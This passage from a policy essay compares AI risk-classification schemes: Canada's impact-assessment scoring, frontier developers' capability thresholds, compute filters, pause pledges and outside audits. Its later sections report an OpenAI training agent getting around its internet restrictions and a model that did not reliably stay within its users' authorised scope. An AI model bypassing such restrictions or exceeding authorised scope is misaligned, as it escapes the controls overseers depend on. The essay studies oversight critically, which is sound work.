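The mitigation answers have problems too. The department answered "no" to the question of whether clients would have a recourse process for challenging a decision, but it still qualified for the full deduction. It also claimed a point for using information only in a closed system, with no connection to any other system, although it had answered a few pages earlier that the assistant would interface with other IT systems. The people who filled in the form may have understood the two questions differently, but the published assessment contains no explanation for the discrepancy.

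Level II may still be a sensible grade, because the assistant was a prototype, a person would make every decision, and the department could correct a wrong payment. But a reader has to find these reasons in the text boxes. A tool with simple data and much worse effects could also score 46.

Scores from different versions of the tool are also hard to compare. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that prioritises employment insurance claims for recalculation show a score of 27 and Level II. Another employment insurance tool scored 30 but was placed at Level I in the government's published results. The most likely explanation is that the maximum score changed between the two assessments. Thirty is 24% of 126, while 27 could exceed 25% only if the maximum were below 108. Every published score should therefore come with its maximum, and ideally with the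 points for each area.

The form has improved in one respect. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* criticised an earlier version for subjective yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes of a decision were very high, with no room for explanation. The spring 2025 wording on GCcollab does not include that question, and officials must instead describe how they chose a grade for the effect on rights and freedoms. The form still does not define the difference between "moderate" and "high". Officials must also give one grade covering equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, even though a system could seriously invade people's privacy while treating them all equally.

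### Low scores can offset a severe harm

The basic fault in adding points is that a low score in one area can offset a severe harm in another. A project that scores the maximum for impact (52) and for the decision (8), and zero for everything else, gets 60 of 169 points (35.5%). That puts it at Level II, "moderate impact", even though every answer about its effects is the worst available.

Conversely, a system that the department believes will hardly affect anyone can be rated Level III, "high impact". For example, a project with the maximum score for project, system, algorithm and data, but no points for impact or the decision, has 109 points, or 64.5%.

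These are extreme cases, as is the project whose score falls from 90 to 76.5, and departments are unlikely to publish assessments like these. For instance, a system that makes serious decisions about people will normally use personal data, which adds points. But the cases show how much the risk level depends on the less important questions. A project with the worst possible effects needs 27 more points to reach Level III, or 69 more to reach Level IV (very high impact). Those 69 points are almost two thirds of the 109 available outside the impact and decision areas.

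A small, simple system could easily fall short of a higher risk level. For example, a department might write a program that uses a dozen rules and data from a single database to recommend which people to deport. It would score low on the algorithm, because the department wrote it and can explain every step, and fairly low on data, because it uses only one source. Neither fact reduces the harm to someone the department wrongly deports.

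The 2025 revision, which added many questions, did not correct this. The impact and decision areas together accounted for 49 of 126 points (39%) on the earlier scoring page, and now account for 35.5%. The system and algorithm areas grew from 6 points to 32, presumably because officials wanted to learn more about the technology. That is a good reason to ask more questions, but not every useful question needs to affect the score.

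The score also leaves out how often the system makes mistakes, because none of the risk questions in the 2025 wording asks for an error rate. Two benefits tools that each handle 10,000 claims a year could get the same raw score even if one is wrong in 1% of cases and the other in 20%, a difference between 100 mistakes and 2,000. Ziosi and colleagues, by contrast, follow a safety standard that defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm.

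Adding points still has advantages. Several moderate harms can matter as much as one severe harm, and a total can reflect that. A single careless or dishonest answer usually changes the result by only a few points. Departments can also see where their points come from and might, for example, decide to use less personal data.

But the tool makes it easy to work backwards from the desired result. Version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's online form, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, takes at least 35 minutes to complete, displays the impact level and all three scores, and keeps the answers on the user's own computer. Officials may use it as often as they like. A team can use it to compare two designs, but also to find out which answers would bring its system down to Level II, and nobody outside the team would see the earlier attempts.

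A minimum level would solve much of the problem while keeping the total score. If a decision could have a very high impact on someone's rights, health or income, and nobody could reverse it, the project should be at Level III or above regardless of the other answers. Safety engineers already set goals this way. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life", and good documentation cannot make up for a breach of that goal.

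The drawback is that the risk level would depend much more on two answers. A department narrowly caught by the rule would be tempted to tick "difficult to reverse" instead of "irreversible". The Treasury Board would have to define those options with examples, and someone outside the project should check the answers. Even so, two decisive answers are easier to check carefully than 65 answers that each matter a little.

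### Thresholds for a single capability

Frontier safety frameworks already use such a rule. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model is rated High if it could make existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and Critical if it could open up new routes.

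In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that currently limit large hacking operations, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting the kinds of flaws that attackers use. It reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

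Anthropic has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with only basic technical training. CB-2 covers help for more capable groups that want to create novel weapons, which could do far more damage.

In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Neither company had to weigh these findings against anything else. Having no ability at all in another area, such as biology for Astra or coding for Opus 5.5, would not have changed either model's classification.

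If OpenAI instead added points, with one for High and two for Critical in each of its three categories, a model that was Critical in cybersecurity and below High in the other two would score two out of six, or 33%. That is Level II, "moderate impact", in the Canadian brackets. A single trigger is the better method for catastrophic harm because an attacker needs only one dangerous capability.

The method has the opposite weakness to the Canadian one, because it does not add up near misses. A model could fall just short of the thresholds for hacking and for working without supervision, yet someone who combined the two abilities might be able to run an attack that neither threshold describes. A developer that checks each category separately could correctly report that its model had crossed no threshold. Developers should therefore also test a few combinations of abilities, starting with those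 that appear together in their own threat models.

Thresholds also discard information. Two versions of a model may be almost equally capable but get different labels, while a model just over the CB-1 threshold gets the same label as one that has nearly reached CB-2. Developers can reduce the problem by publishing the test results with the classification, so readers can see how close the model is to a threshold.

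A threshold's usefulness also depends on its wording. The cybersecurity definition leaves people to decide what counts as "many" systems and how well-defended a target must be. Canadian officials have the same difficulty with "moderate" and "high", but it matters more here because no other answer can reduce the effect of a mistake. When Anthropic's employees misunderstood the AI R&D-4 threshold in the survey on Opus 4.6, their answers were directly relevant to the outcome.

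The two methods also measure different things, so a level in one scheme cannot replace a level in the other. OpenAI's classification of Astra does not help a benefits department decide how serious it would be if the model left a fact out of a claimant's file. As Relins and Birks point out, the stakes depend on where an output goes. A department could reasonably rate a tool Level I even if it runs on a model with a Critical capability, provided the tool gives users no access to that capability.

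### Training compute as a first filter

Capability tests take months, and most AI models are far too weak to justify them. Regulators therefore need a way to choose which models to examine before testing begins, and they have settled on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26.

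For a large language model, a common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just below the EU threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the result is 3.6 × 10^25. That model is above the EU threshold but still well below California's.

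Training compute has several advantages as the basis for a regulatory threshold. Developers can calculate it before training begins, because they have to reserve and pay for the hardware. Auditors can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, at least among models from the same period. A compute threshold also spares universities and small companies, which could not afford such a large training run, from having to prove that their models are harmless.

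But training compute misses much of what determines a model's risk. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. A specialised model for designing proteins may be more relevant to biological weapons than a much larger chatbot.

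Users can also make a model more capable after training, for example by letting it reason for longer or giving it better tools. Experimental supporting tools improved Opus 4.6's performance without adding to its training compute.

The filter can also flag models that don't need assessment. A developer could use 10^26 operations to train on poor data and get a mediocre model. This is less worrying than missing a dangerous model, because the result is an unnecessary assessment for a company that could afford the training run.

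The EU law provides a way to correct both kinds of mistake. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has comparable capabilities or impact. This makes the threshold easier to defend, because it determines only who has to explain first, not the final classification. A purely numerical rule needs regular updates to correct the same mistakes.

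Compute thresholds therefore resemble the Canadian scope test more than the Canadian score. They determine which models need a closer look but don't measure how dangerous a model is. A model trained with 10^27 operations is not ten times as dangerous as one trained with 10^26, and it may be no more dangerous if its developer has made it much harder to misuse.

### When the evidence is uncertain

All three methods end in a definite answer, even when the evidence behind it is weak. They differ in who benefits from the doubt.

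In Canada's assessment tool, uncertainty usually favors the department, because officials choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. The result is also a single number, which makes it look more certain than it is. Suppose a project has 80 points, but its team does not know the answers to five questions, each worth up to three points. The true score could be from 80 to 95, which would put the project at Level II or Level III. The tool could show that range without any new questions, and a department whose range crossed a boundary between levels would know which answers to investigate.

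The EU's compute threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk that the developer has to rebut. The regulator doesn't first have to prove that the model can cause serious harm, which would be difficult if it had never had access to the model.

Developers can also use precautionary classification, which means treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold because they cannot rule out that it has. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold for weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, so it applied the stronger safeguards.

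A calculation shows why this makes sense for catastrophic risks. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *H* the expected harm if it is and the developer does nothing, *r* the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having if *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*. If they would prevent half the harm, and the harm is 1,000 times their cost, they are worthwhile if *p* is above 0.2%. If the harm is only ten times their cost, as it might be for a minor administrative tool, *p* has to be above 20%.

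These figures are invented, but the difference between them matters. A government would waste a great deal of effort if it treated every chatbot of uncertain risk as Level IV. But a developer that waits until its model is more likely than not able to help build a biological weapon has waited far too long. The broad lowest option in Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 was a problem for the same reason.

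Precaution has drawbacks that the formula does not fully capture. Biologists and security researchers may lose access to a model that would have helped them develop vaccines or repair software. Tests also cannot rule out every risk. If a developer had to prove that no user could get dangerous help from its model, every capable model would fail, and the classification would no longer distinguish between them.

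Precautionary classification can also make the labels harder to interpret over time. If one model has been shown to cross a threshold and another has the same label only because its tests were inconclusive, readers cannot tell whether capabilities have grown or tests have become less useful. Developers could avoid this by saying for each model whether they have demonstrated the capability, cannot rule it out, or have good evidence that the model lacks it.

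The larger problem is that a developer decides for itself when to be cautious. Anthropic chose the stricter classification for Opus 4 because it could not rule out the risk, but for Opus 4.6 it relied on its staff survey and chose the more lenient one. Although the thresholds concerned different risks, the two cases show how much freedom a company has when its tests can no longer settle the classification.

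A developer could give up some of that freedom in advance. Its framework could state that a model that reaches the cutoff on the automated tests counts as over the threshold until other evidence of a specified kind shows that it is not. Under this rule, Opus 4.6 would initially have been treated as over the AI R&D-4 threshold, and Anthropic would have needed better evidence than its survey to change that. The company might have paid for some unnecessary safeguards, but it would no longer have benefited from a badly worded survey question.

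## Attaching duties to the risk level

Under the Canadian directive, a system's risk level determines what the department must do next. Frontier developers also attach duties to their thresholds, including some the directive does not use, such as withholding some of a system's functions or stopping work on it.

### The duties at each Canadian level

The table below follows the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft that officials circulated seven months before the Treasury Board amended the directive in June 2025. The final text numbers its sections differently, and some details may also have changed. The row on expert review comes from the Government of Canada's guide for reviewers, which uses the new numbering.

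| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice through every service channel | As Level I | Notice must also direct clients to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; people check its quality and can override it | As Level I | A person reviews the system's output and makes the final decision | As Level III |
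| Explanation | General explanation on a public website | Also an individual explanation when the department refuses a benefit or service or takes regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required, with measures against the risks it finds | As Level II | As Level II |
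| Staff training | How to use and explain the system, in outline | As Level I | Recurring, and includes how the technology works | As Level III |

The duties increase unevenly from one level to the next. Level II adds an outside expert, the group analysis and individual explanations. Level III adds no further expert but requires a person to decide every case. Level IV mainly adds a second expert and higher-level approval.

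Other duties are the same at every level. The Government of Canada requires departments to get legal advice before development, test and monitor results, and give clients any applicable ways to challenge a decision. Departments must also publish the AIA, whatever its result. The 2024 draft would require them to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. They would also have to keep the right to test a vendor's software if needed for an audit or court case.

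These common duties matter because they apply even when a department has chosen the wrong level. If a Level I system wrongly refuses people, monitoring and complaints may reveal the error even though no expert examined the system. But the duties leave room for interpretation. The 2023 directive required departments to provide "any applicable recourse options", which is little help if a department decides that none applies. The draft added that the options must be timely, effective and easy to access.

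### Why duties rise with the level

Scaling duties to the risk level applies an existing principle of administrative law to software. The Government of Canada's 2023 directive defined procedural fairness as a principle that requires more as a decision becomes more significant and has a greater effect on a person's rights. Someone who faces deportation is entitled to more procedure than someone whose parking permit is delayed.

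Attaching duties to the risk level also puts limited expertise where it can prevent the most harm. The reviewers' guide suggests allowing one to three months for an expert review. Suppose a department has 20 projects, five of which could seriously hurt someone, and can pay for ten months of expert work a year. If it divides that time equally, each project gets two weeks. If it reviews only the five serious projects, each gets two months, which might be long enough to test the software instead of only reading its documentation.

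The Government of Canada's published assessment of a machine-learning tool for employment insurance is an example of the light end of the scale. The tool helps staff put active claims first. Under the rules of the time, its Level I results page listed no expert review, group analysis, notice or direct human involvement. That may be reasonable if the tool only changes the order in which officers open files, since an officer still decides each claim. But delay can also hurt people, and a claimant whose file was always placed last would have had no notice that software put it there.

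### What a lower level saves

That tool scored 30, close to the boundary with Level II. If the maximum was 126, three more points would have moved it up, and a single "yes" can add that many. One different answer could therefore have triggered requirements for an outside expert, a notice to claimants and the group analysis, though nothing suggests that the department adjusted its answers.

Project teams are probably most tempted to understate risk at the boundary between Levels II and III. Suppose a benefits system handles 10,000 claims a year and an officer needs 15 minutes to review one. At Level III, officers review every claim, which takes 2,500 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs. At Level II, the department could check a sample of 5%, which takes 125 hours. The department mostly pays for an expert review once, but having officers make the decisions reduces the savings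 it bought the software for every year. Even an honest team could understate the risk by choosing the milder answer whenever two answers seem equally defensible.

An expert who might correct a system's risk level reviews it only if the level the department assigned requires expert review. Under the guide, reviewers first check the AIA answers and confirm the level, and should not continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. This protects against a department labelling a Level III system as Level II, but not against it labelling a Level II system as Level I, because no reviewer sees that system.

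Canada has found a partial remedy for the temptation to aim for a low risk level, perhaps without intending to. The 2023 directive required no notice, training or special approval at Level I, and the 2024 draft introduced all three, so a department gains less by staying at that level. This approach works best for duties that cost little. A notice to clients costs almost nothing per decision, so there is little reason to reserve it for the higher levels. Requiring a human decision in every case is too expensive to extend to the lower levels, so departments still have a reason to stay below the level where that duty begins.

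A department can also assign the right risk level and then do only the minimum. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that people putting it into practice had looked for "the bar that they'd need to meet", and that nobody had developed one. An officer who has to approve 200 recommendations in a working day has a little over two minutes for each. Without a bar to meet, the department can truthfully report that a person made every decision, as the rule on human decisions requires, even though the claimant gains very little.

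The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that an assistant deputy minister sign a summary of how each system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would then publish an annual overview. Later official guidance refers to a reporting duty under the same section number, so the Treasury Board probably adopted some version of the proposal. Requiring a signature gives one named official a reason to ask whether the system complies, but it does not verify what that official is told.

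### Duties that can wait

A high risk level protects people only once the duties attached to it apply. When Canada strengthened its directive in April 2023, it gave existing systems a year to meet several of the new requirements, including those on bias testing, explanations and expert review. Even new systems had six months. Transition periods are normal because departments need time to complete reviews, but clients had less protection in the meantime.

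In the United States, the Biden administration's memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024 required federal agencies to put safeguards in place by 1 December 2024 for AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. Agencies could ask the White House budget office for an extension of up to one year for a particular use. Of 227 such uses in the 2024 inventory, 206 (91%) reportedly received an extension, leaving 21 that had to meet the deadline, obtain a waiver or stop.

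The memorandum allowed those extensions, and agencies had only about eight months to prepare. An agency might have completed almost every safeguard and needed the extra time for one. Stopping immediately could also have done harm, for instance if a hospital relied on the tool to spot patients who were getting worse. Still, if agencies can postpone a duty for nine out of ten uses, the duty is better evidence of what the government hopes they will do than of how they treat people today.

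The delay grew in April 2025, when the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which gave agencies another year. An agency with an extension to December 2025 now had until early April 2026. It could have followed the rules and still used a high-impact system without all the safeguards for 16 months after the first deadline.

After April 2026, an agency can still continue a non-compliant use under a waiver. The agency's own chief AI officer may waive a requirement in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The first ground is sensible because a safeguard can occasionally do more harm than good, but the second is broad enough to cover a staff shortage. It is unclear how many high-impact uses have continued under waivers since the deadline, and without that number nobody can tell whether the 445 uses that agencies marked as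 high-impact have the required safeguards.

Postponement would be easier to accept if it came with limits. Until an agency finishes its impact assessment, for example, it could use the tool to approve applications but not to refuse them. It could also publish which safeguard is missing and when it expects to have it. The agency would then have a reason to finish, because the extension would restrict how it could use the tool.

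### When nobody knows how to meet the duty

Some duties may remain hard to meet even with more time. From Level II upwards, the Canadian draft requires a department that refuses a benefit to explain clearly to the client how the system reached its output, including the main factors. It suggests describing the decision tree, or the scoring or weights of certain factors. A department can do that for a program with a dozen rules.

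A department that uses a large language model often can't meet the duty to explain a refusal, because the reasons a model gives for its text are often not what produced it, as Relins and Birks point out. The department could explain which documents it gave the model and how the officer used the summary, which would be honest and useful, but it could not reliably say why the model left out a particular medical letter. It then has to avoid using the model for refusals, accept a weaker explanation, or send the client a plausible explanation that may not be true. The fixed duty gives the right result only if the department is willing to do without the model.

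Frontier developers face this problem on a larger scale because they make promises about models that do not exist yet. A developer may promise to protect a future model from theft by the most capable governments without knowing whether any company can do that while thousands of employees and customers use the model. It may also promise to prevent an AI agent from exceeding its instructions, even though no one yet has a reliable way to do so.

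OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required sufficient safeguards before the release of a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needed them during development, because such a model could do damage inside the company. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be sufficient for the Critical level, and the framework required it to halt further development until it had. This is a reasonable way to write a commitment about unknown technology, because a developer knows how to stop development even when it doesn't know what safeguards the technology will need.

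The Canadian scale has no such stop. Even a Level IV system can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it. In its 2024 review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed a separate list of unacceptable uses, such as police action based only on a predicted probability of crime, which would be prohibited regardless of their score. Frontier developers cannot rely on such a list alone, because they worry about abilities that could serve many purposes.

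But a promise to halt is also the most expensive promise a company can make. It may cost little while the dangerous model is years away, but the company may have to keep it when the model is nearly ready to sell and competitors are about to release theirs.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, committing to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

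The stated reason was competition. If a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the dangerous technology may arrive almost as soon, and the careful developer will have less influence over how people build and regulate it. The new version relies more on published plans for future safeguards and on regular risk reports.

This argument can be correct. A pause removes the risk that Anthropic's own model causes a catastrophe, but it adds risk if a rival with weaker safeguards takes the lead. It reduces the total risk only if the risk it removes is greater than the risk it adds. A company that really is much more careful than its rivals could therefore do harm by pausing, and a rule that requires it to do so would be a bad one.

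The problem is that Anthropic estimates both numbers itself. Outsiders cannot measure either one, and Anthropic earns money if it decides that *b* is larger. Every competitor can reason the same way about the others, so all may continue even though each would prefer that everyone stopped. The condition about a significant lead also makes the promise weakest when competition is closest, which is when a company is most likely to cut corners.

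Critics took the change as a sign that such promises do not last, and the news site Transformer (2026) headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses*. That headline was too strong as a prediction, because Anthropic announced in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. This was much narrower than stopping the development of a model, but it shows that a company can still pause after removing a promise to do so, and the promise would not have guaranteed a pause anyway.

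The old pledge had some value even if Anthropic might not have kept it. Employees, customers and journalists could have held the company to its clear wording, and breaking the pledge would have damaged its reputation. Under the new wording, Anthropic can continue and truthfully say that it has followed its policy.

### OpenAI's limits and pauses

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, and paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stronger controls. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

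OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. Limiting access this way lets a company sell a model for office work and programming without giving every customer its most dangerous ability. It works only as long as the filter recognises dangerous requests and the testers keep control of their access.

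Later that month OpenAI went further, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. It promised to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). Inference with tool use means running a finished model with access to tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI planned to resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It did not commit to a date, which was sensible because nobody knew how long the safeguards would take. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it is confident, and outsiders cannot see when it has met that condition.

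Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Reuters (2026) reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. Dropping the whole planned release is a stronger sign of restraint than limiting Astra's cyber functions. No published level clearly required OpenAI to do this, since none of the three tracked categories in the 2025 framework covered staying within authorised scope.

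### Who can release an organisation from its duty

The cases differ in what made the organisation act and in who could have let it off.

| Duty or step | What it rests on | Who can waive or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides each case at Canadian Levels III and IV | Government policy | Treasury Board |
| Safeguards for high-impact AI in US agencies | White House memorandum | The agency's chief AI officer, for a single use |
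| Anthropic's pledge to pause, until February 2026 | Public promise | Anthropic |
| Limits on Astra's cyber functions | Public promise of sufficient safeguards; OpenAI chose the form | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Partly its framework, mostly its own choice | OpenAI |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own choice | OpenAI |

The Canadian duty is the firmest, because a department that wants to avoid it has to persuade someone outside the department. The 2023 directive also allowed the Treasury Board to respond to non-compliance with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act, the law on how the government manages its money. The American duty depends more on the agency that wants to use the system, since that agency's own officer can waive it.

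Law plays a small part in the four frontier cases. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, which makes a public promise enforceable in court. But a developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can lawfully remove a duty shortly before it would apply. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice commit to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but they set the criteria for acceptable risk themselves.

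OpenAI's record in 2026 is nevertheless evidence that companies sometimes do more than rules require. Holding back a finished model and leaving expensive computers idle both cost money. OpenAI had other reasons for restraint, because its agents had already caused public incidents and another could have brought lawsuits or stricter laws. Those reasons may weaken when memories of the incidents fade or a competitor releases something better.

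A legislator who does not want to prescribe safeguards for unknown technology could at least make it harder for developers to withdraw their safety commitments. The law might require a developer to announce any weakening of its framework six months in advance, and to apply the old version to every model whose training has already begun. The developer could still change its mind about what is safe, but it would have to do so before it knew which of its models the old version would block.

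## Checking the answers from outside

OpenAI decided for itself when GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to release, and a Canadian department supplies the answers that determine its own system's impact level. Outsiders can check such decisions in four ways, which are often all called "audits" although each reveals different mistakes. The table applies them to a benefits department that has bought software to recommend whether to approve or refuse claims.

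| Check | What the checker works with | A mistake it can reveal | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the document | The completed assessment and supporting papers | Two answers contradict each other | The answers agree but are all wrong |
| Testing the system | The working software | It overlooks medical evidence in one claim out of ten | Officers never open the original files |
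| Auditing the process | Staff, records and logs | Officers approve 200 recommendations a day without reading the files | Everyone follows the procedure, but the software is inaccurate |
| Publishing the result | Whatever the department releases | A claimant's own experience contradicts the description | Anything the department left out |

Checkers also differ in what they can do about a mistake. People who review documents or test models can usually only make recommendations, while a regulator may be able to order changes. Members of the public can only complain, campaign or go to court, but there are many of them and the department did not choose them.

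### Canadian peer review

Canada's peer review, which starts at Level II, is mainly a review of documents. Under the Government of Canada's guide, reviewers can come from federal, provincial and municipal government, universities, civil society organisations, vendors and other outside bodies. A department can also ask an advisory board specified by the Treasury Board Secretariat to do the review. Reviewers need a security clearance and at least five years of relevant work experience, though the department may accept a mix of education and experience instead.

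The department chooses the reviewer, pays any fee and checks for conflicts of interest. The guide treats payment itself as a possible conflict. It recommends experts from outside the department and warns that two departments reviewing each other's work could look biased. But nobody outside the department has to approve its choice, so it can always hire the more lenient of two qualified experts.

The guide suggests giving the reviewer material including the AIA, the source code, the origin of the data, the results of bias tests and a summary of the department's consultations. Reviewers should have access to the model where possible, but they do not have to reproduce the department's results. For a tool built on a general-purpose model, the department may have no source code or training data to share. It could still give the reviewer a user account and a few hundred old claims, enough to test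 the tool usefully.

The reviewer writes a report that confirms the impact level, separates major issues from minor ones and recommends changes. The project lead then drafts a response, and the assistant deputy minister considers both before launch. The department must publish the report, or a plain-language summary if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure. The department writes the summary in consultation with the reviewer. The guide encourages the department to publish its response but does not require it, so readers may learn that the reviewer found a serious fault but not whether anyone corrected it.

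The reviewer cannot stop the launch, which is defensible because a reviewer may be mistaken and is not accountable to the claimants whose payments would be delayed. Letting the department both choose its reviewer and keep its response private is harder to defend. Without giving anyone a veto, the Secretariat could choose the reviewer from a list and require departments to publish their responses.

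### The first Canadian AI register

Canada also publishes information about AI systems that never needed an AIA. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a public list of more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, ranging from early research to tools in daily use.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries. They counted the systems by who uses them, who developed them and how far along they are. They also read the descriptions using a framework for public-sector algorithms, which covers how a system supports decisions, how the organisation around it works and how much judgement its staff exercise. One researcher did the initial coding and refined the categories with the other three.

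They found that 86.3% of the systems, or about 353, are for government employees. Many descriptions list shorter backlogs or faster work as expected benefits, but they rarely explain how staff learn to use a system, when they may overrule it or how they should handle a doubtful result. Some entries describe a system as a pilot, others emphasize reliability, and many don't mention possible errors.

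A system for employees can still affect the public. One Canada Border Services Agency tool, which helps flag high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues point out that its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A traveller reading it may not be able to tell whether a flag leads to a quick look at a passport or three hours of questioning.

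The study is better evidence about the register than about the departments. The researchers did not observe anyone at work, so officers may have excellent instructions that no entry mentions. They also did not measure how often two people would code the same entry the same way. Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the Secretariat released the dataset as a rough first version for a consultation that ran until 31 March 2026. Each entry has 23 data categories, counting the English and French versions separately. Scassa suggests adding information about human oversight, so some details may be missing because of the form and not because a department wanted to hide them. The criticism of the design still stands, because officials are unlikely to volunteer what the form does not ask for.

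Das and colleagues also found few completed AIAs connected with the register, and they cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment. Departments may still have followed the rules, since many tools fall outside the directive and 44% of the systems in the register were still in development. But readers can't tell whether a tool needed no AIA or its department failed to complete one. Scassa proposes linking each entry to its assessments. A compulsory field with the options "published", "not required" and "not yet due", plus a reason, would also explain why an assessment is missing.

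The register also excludes AI inside low-risk commercial products, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives virtual assistants as an example. This gap matters for general-purpose AI because an office assistant could be left out because it seems low-risk as a product, even if an eligibility officer uses it on claim files.

### What publication achieves

Publication helps even when the entries are poor. FedScoop could question how the US health department classified its AI only because the department had published inventories in two successive years. Anyone can find the contradictory answers in the Canadian assessment of the pay assistant because that form is public. Das and colleagues needed only the register to identify what it omits.

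Publishing may also change what an organisation does before anyone reads the result. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that registers can have a "disciplinary effect". To fill in an entry, officials have to find out which algorithms they use, what the risks are and whether anyone has dealt with them.

In the same study, de Troya and colleagues worked with eight people from a Dutch municipality, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices, using the city's register entry for a tool that helps caseworkers decide on welfare benefits. Together, they identified hazards that they could not have seen from the register alone, such as claimants being unable to contest a wrong decision. The study was small, but its result fits a suggestion by auditors and researchers that registers should mainly serve watchdogs.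 An ombudsman with 30 similar complaints is probably more likely to study a register entry than a claimant who has just lost a benefit.

### Who can test a frontier model

Outside reviewers of a frontier model need to test it as well as read its documents, because the important question is what the model can do. They need access to the model, independence from its developer and enough time. Their results matter more if somebody can stop a release because of them.

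The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests models by agreement with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary. The arrangement can work well, as when the American team received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. But a developer that dislikes the testers can refuse further testing.

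METR depends on developers in a similar way. It does not accept payment from them for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest, but it has accepted free access and computing credits. It also has to negotiate what it may publish. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. When a developer redacts evidence, as Anthropic did in October 2026, readers have to trust METR's conclusion without being able to follow its reasoning.

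The EU Code of Practice requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. This avoids repeating months of work for a minor update, but the developer itself makes the comparison. The second is for a developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. A developer might easily meet this condition by offering poor terms. The Code slightly reduces the incentive to do this by requiring the developer to count the missing outside test as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

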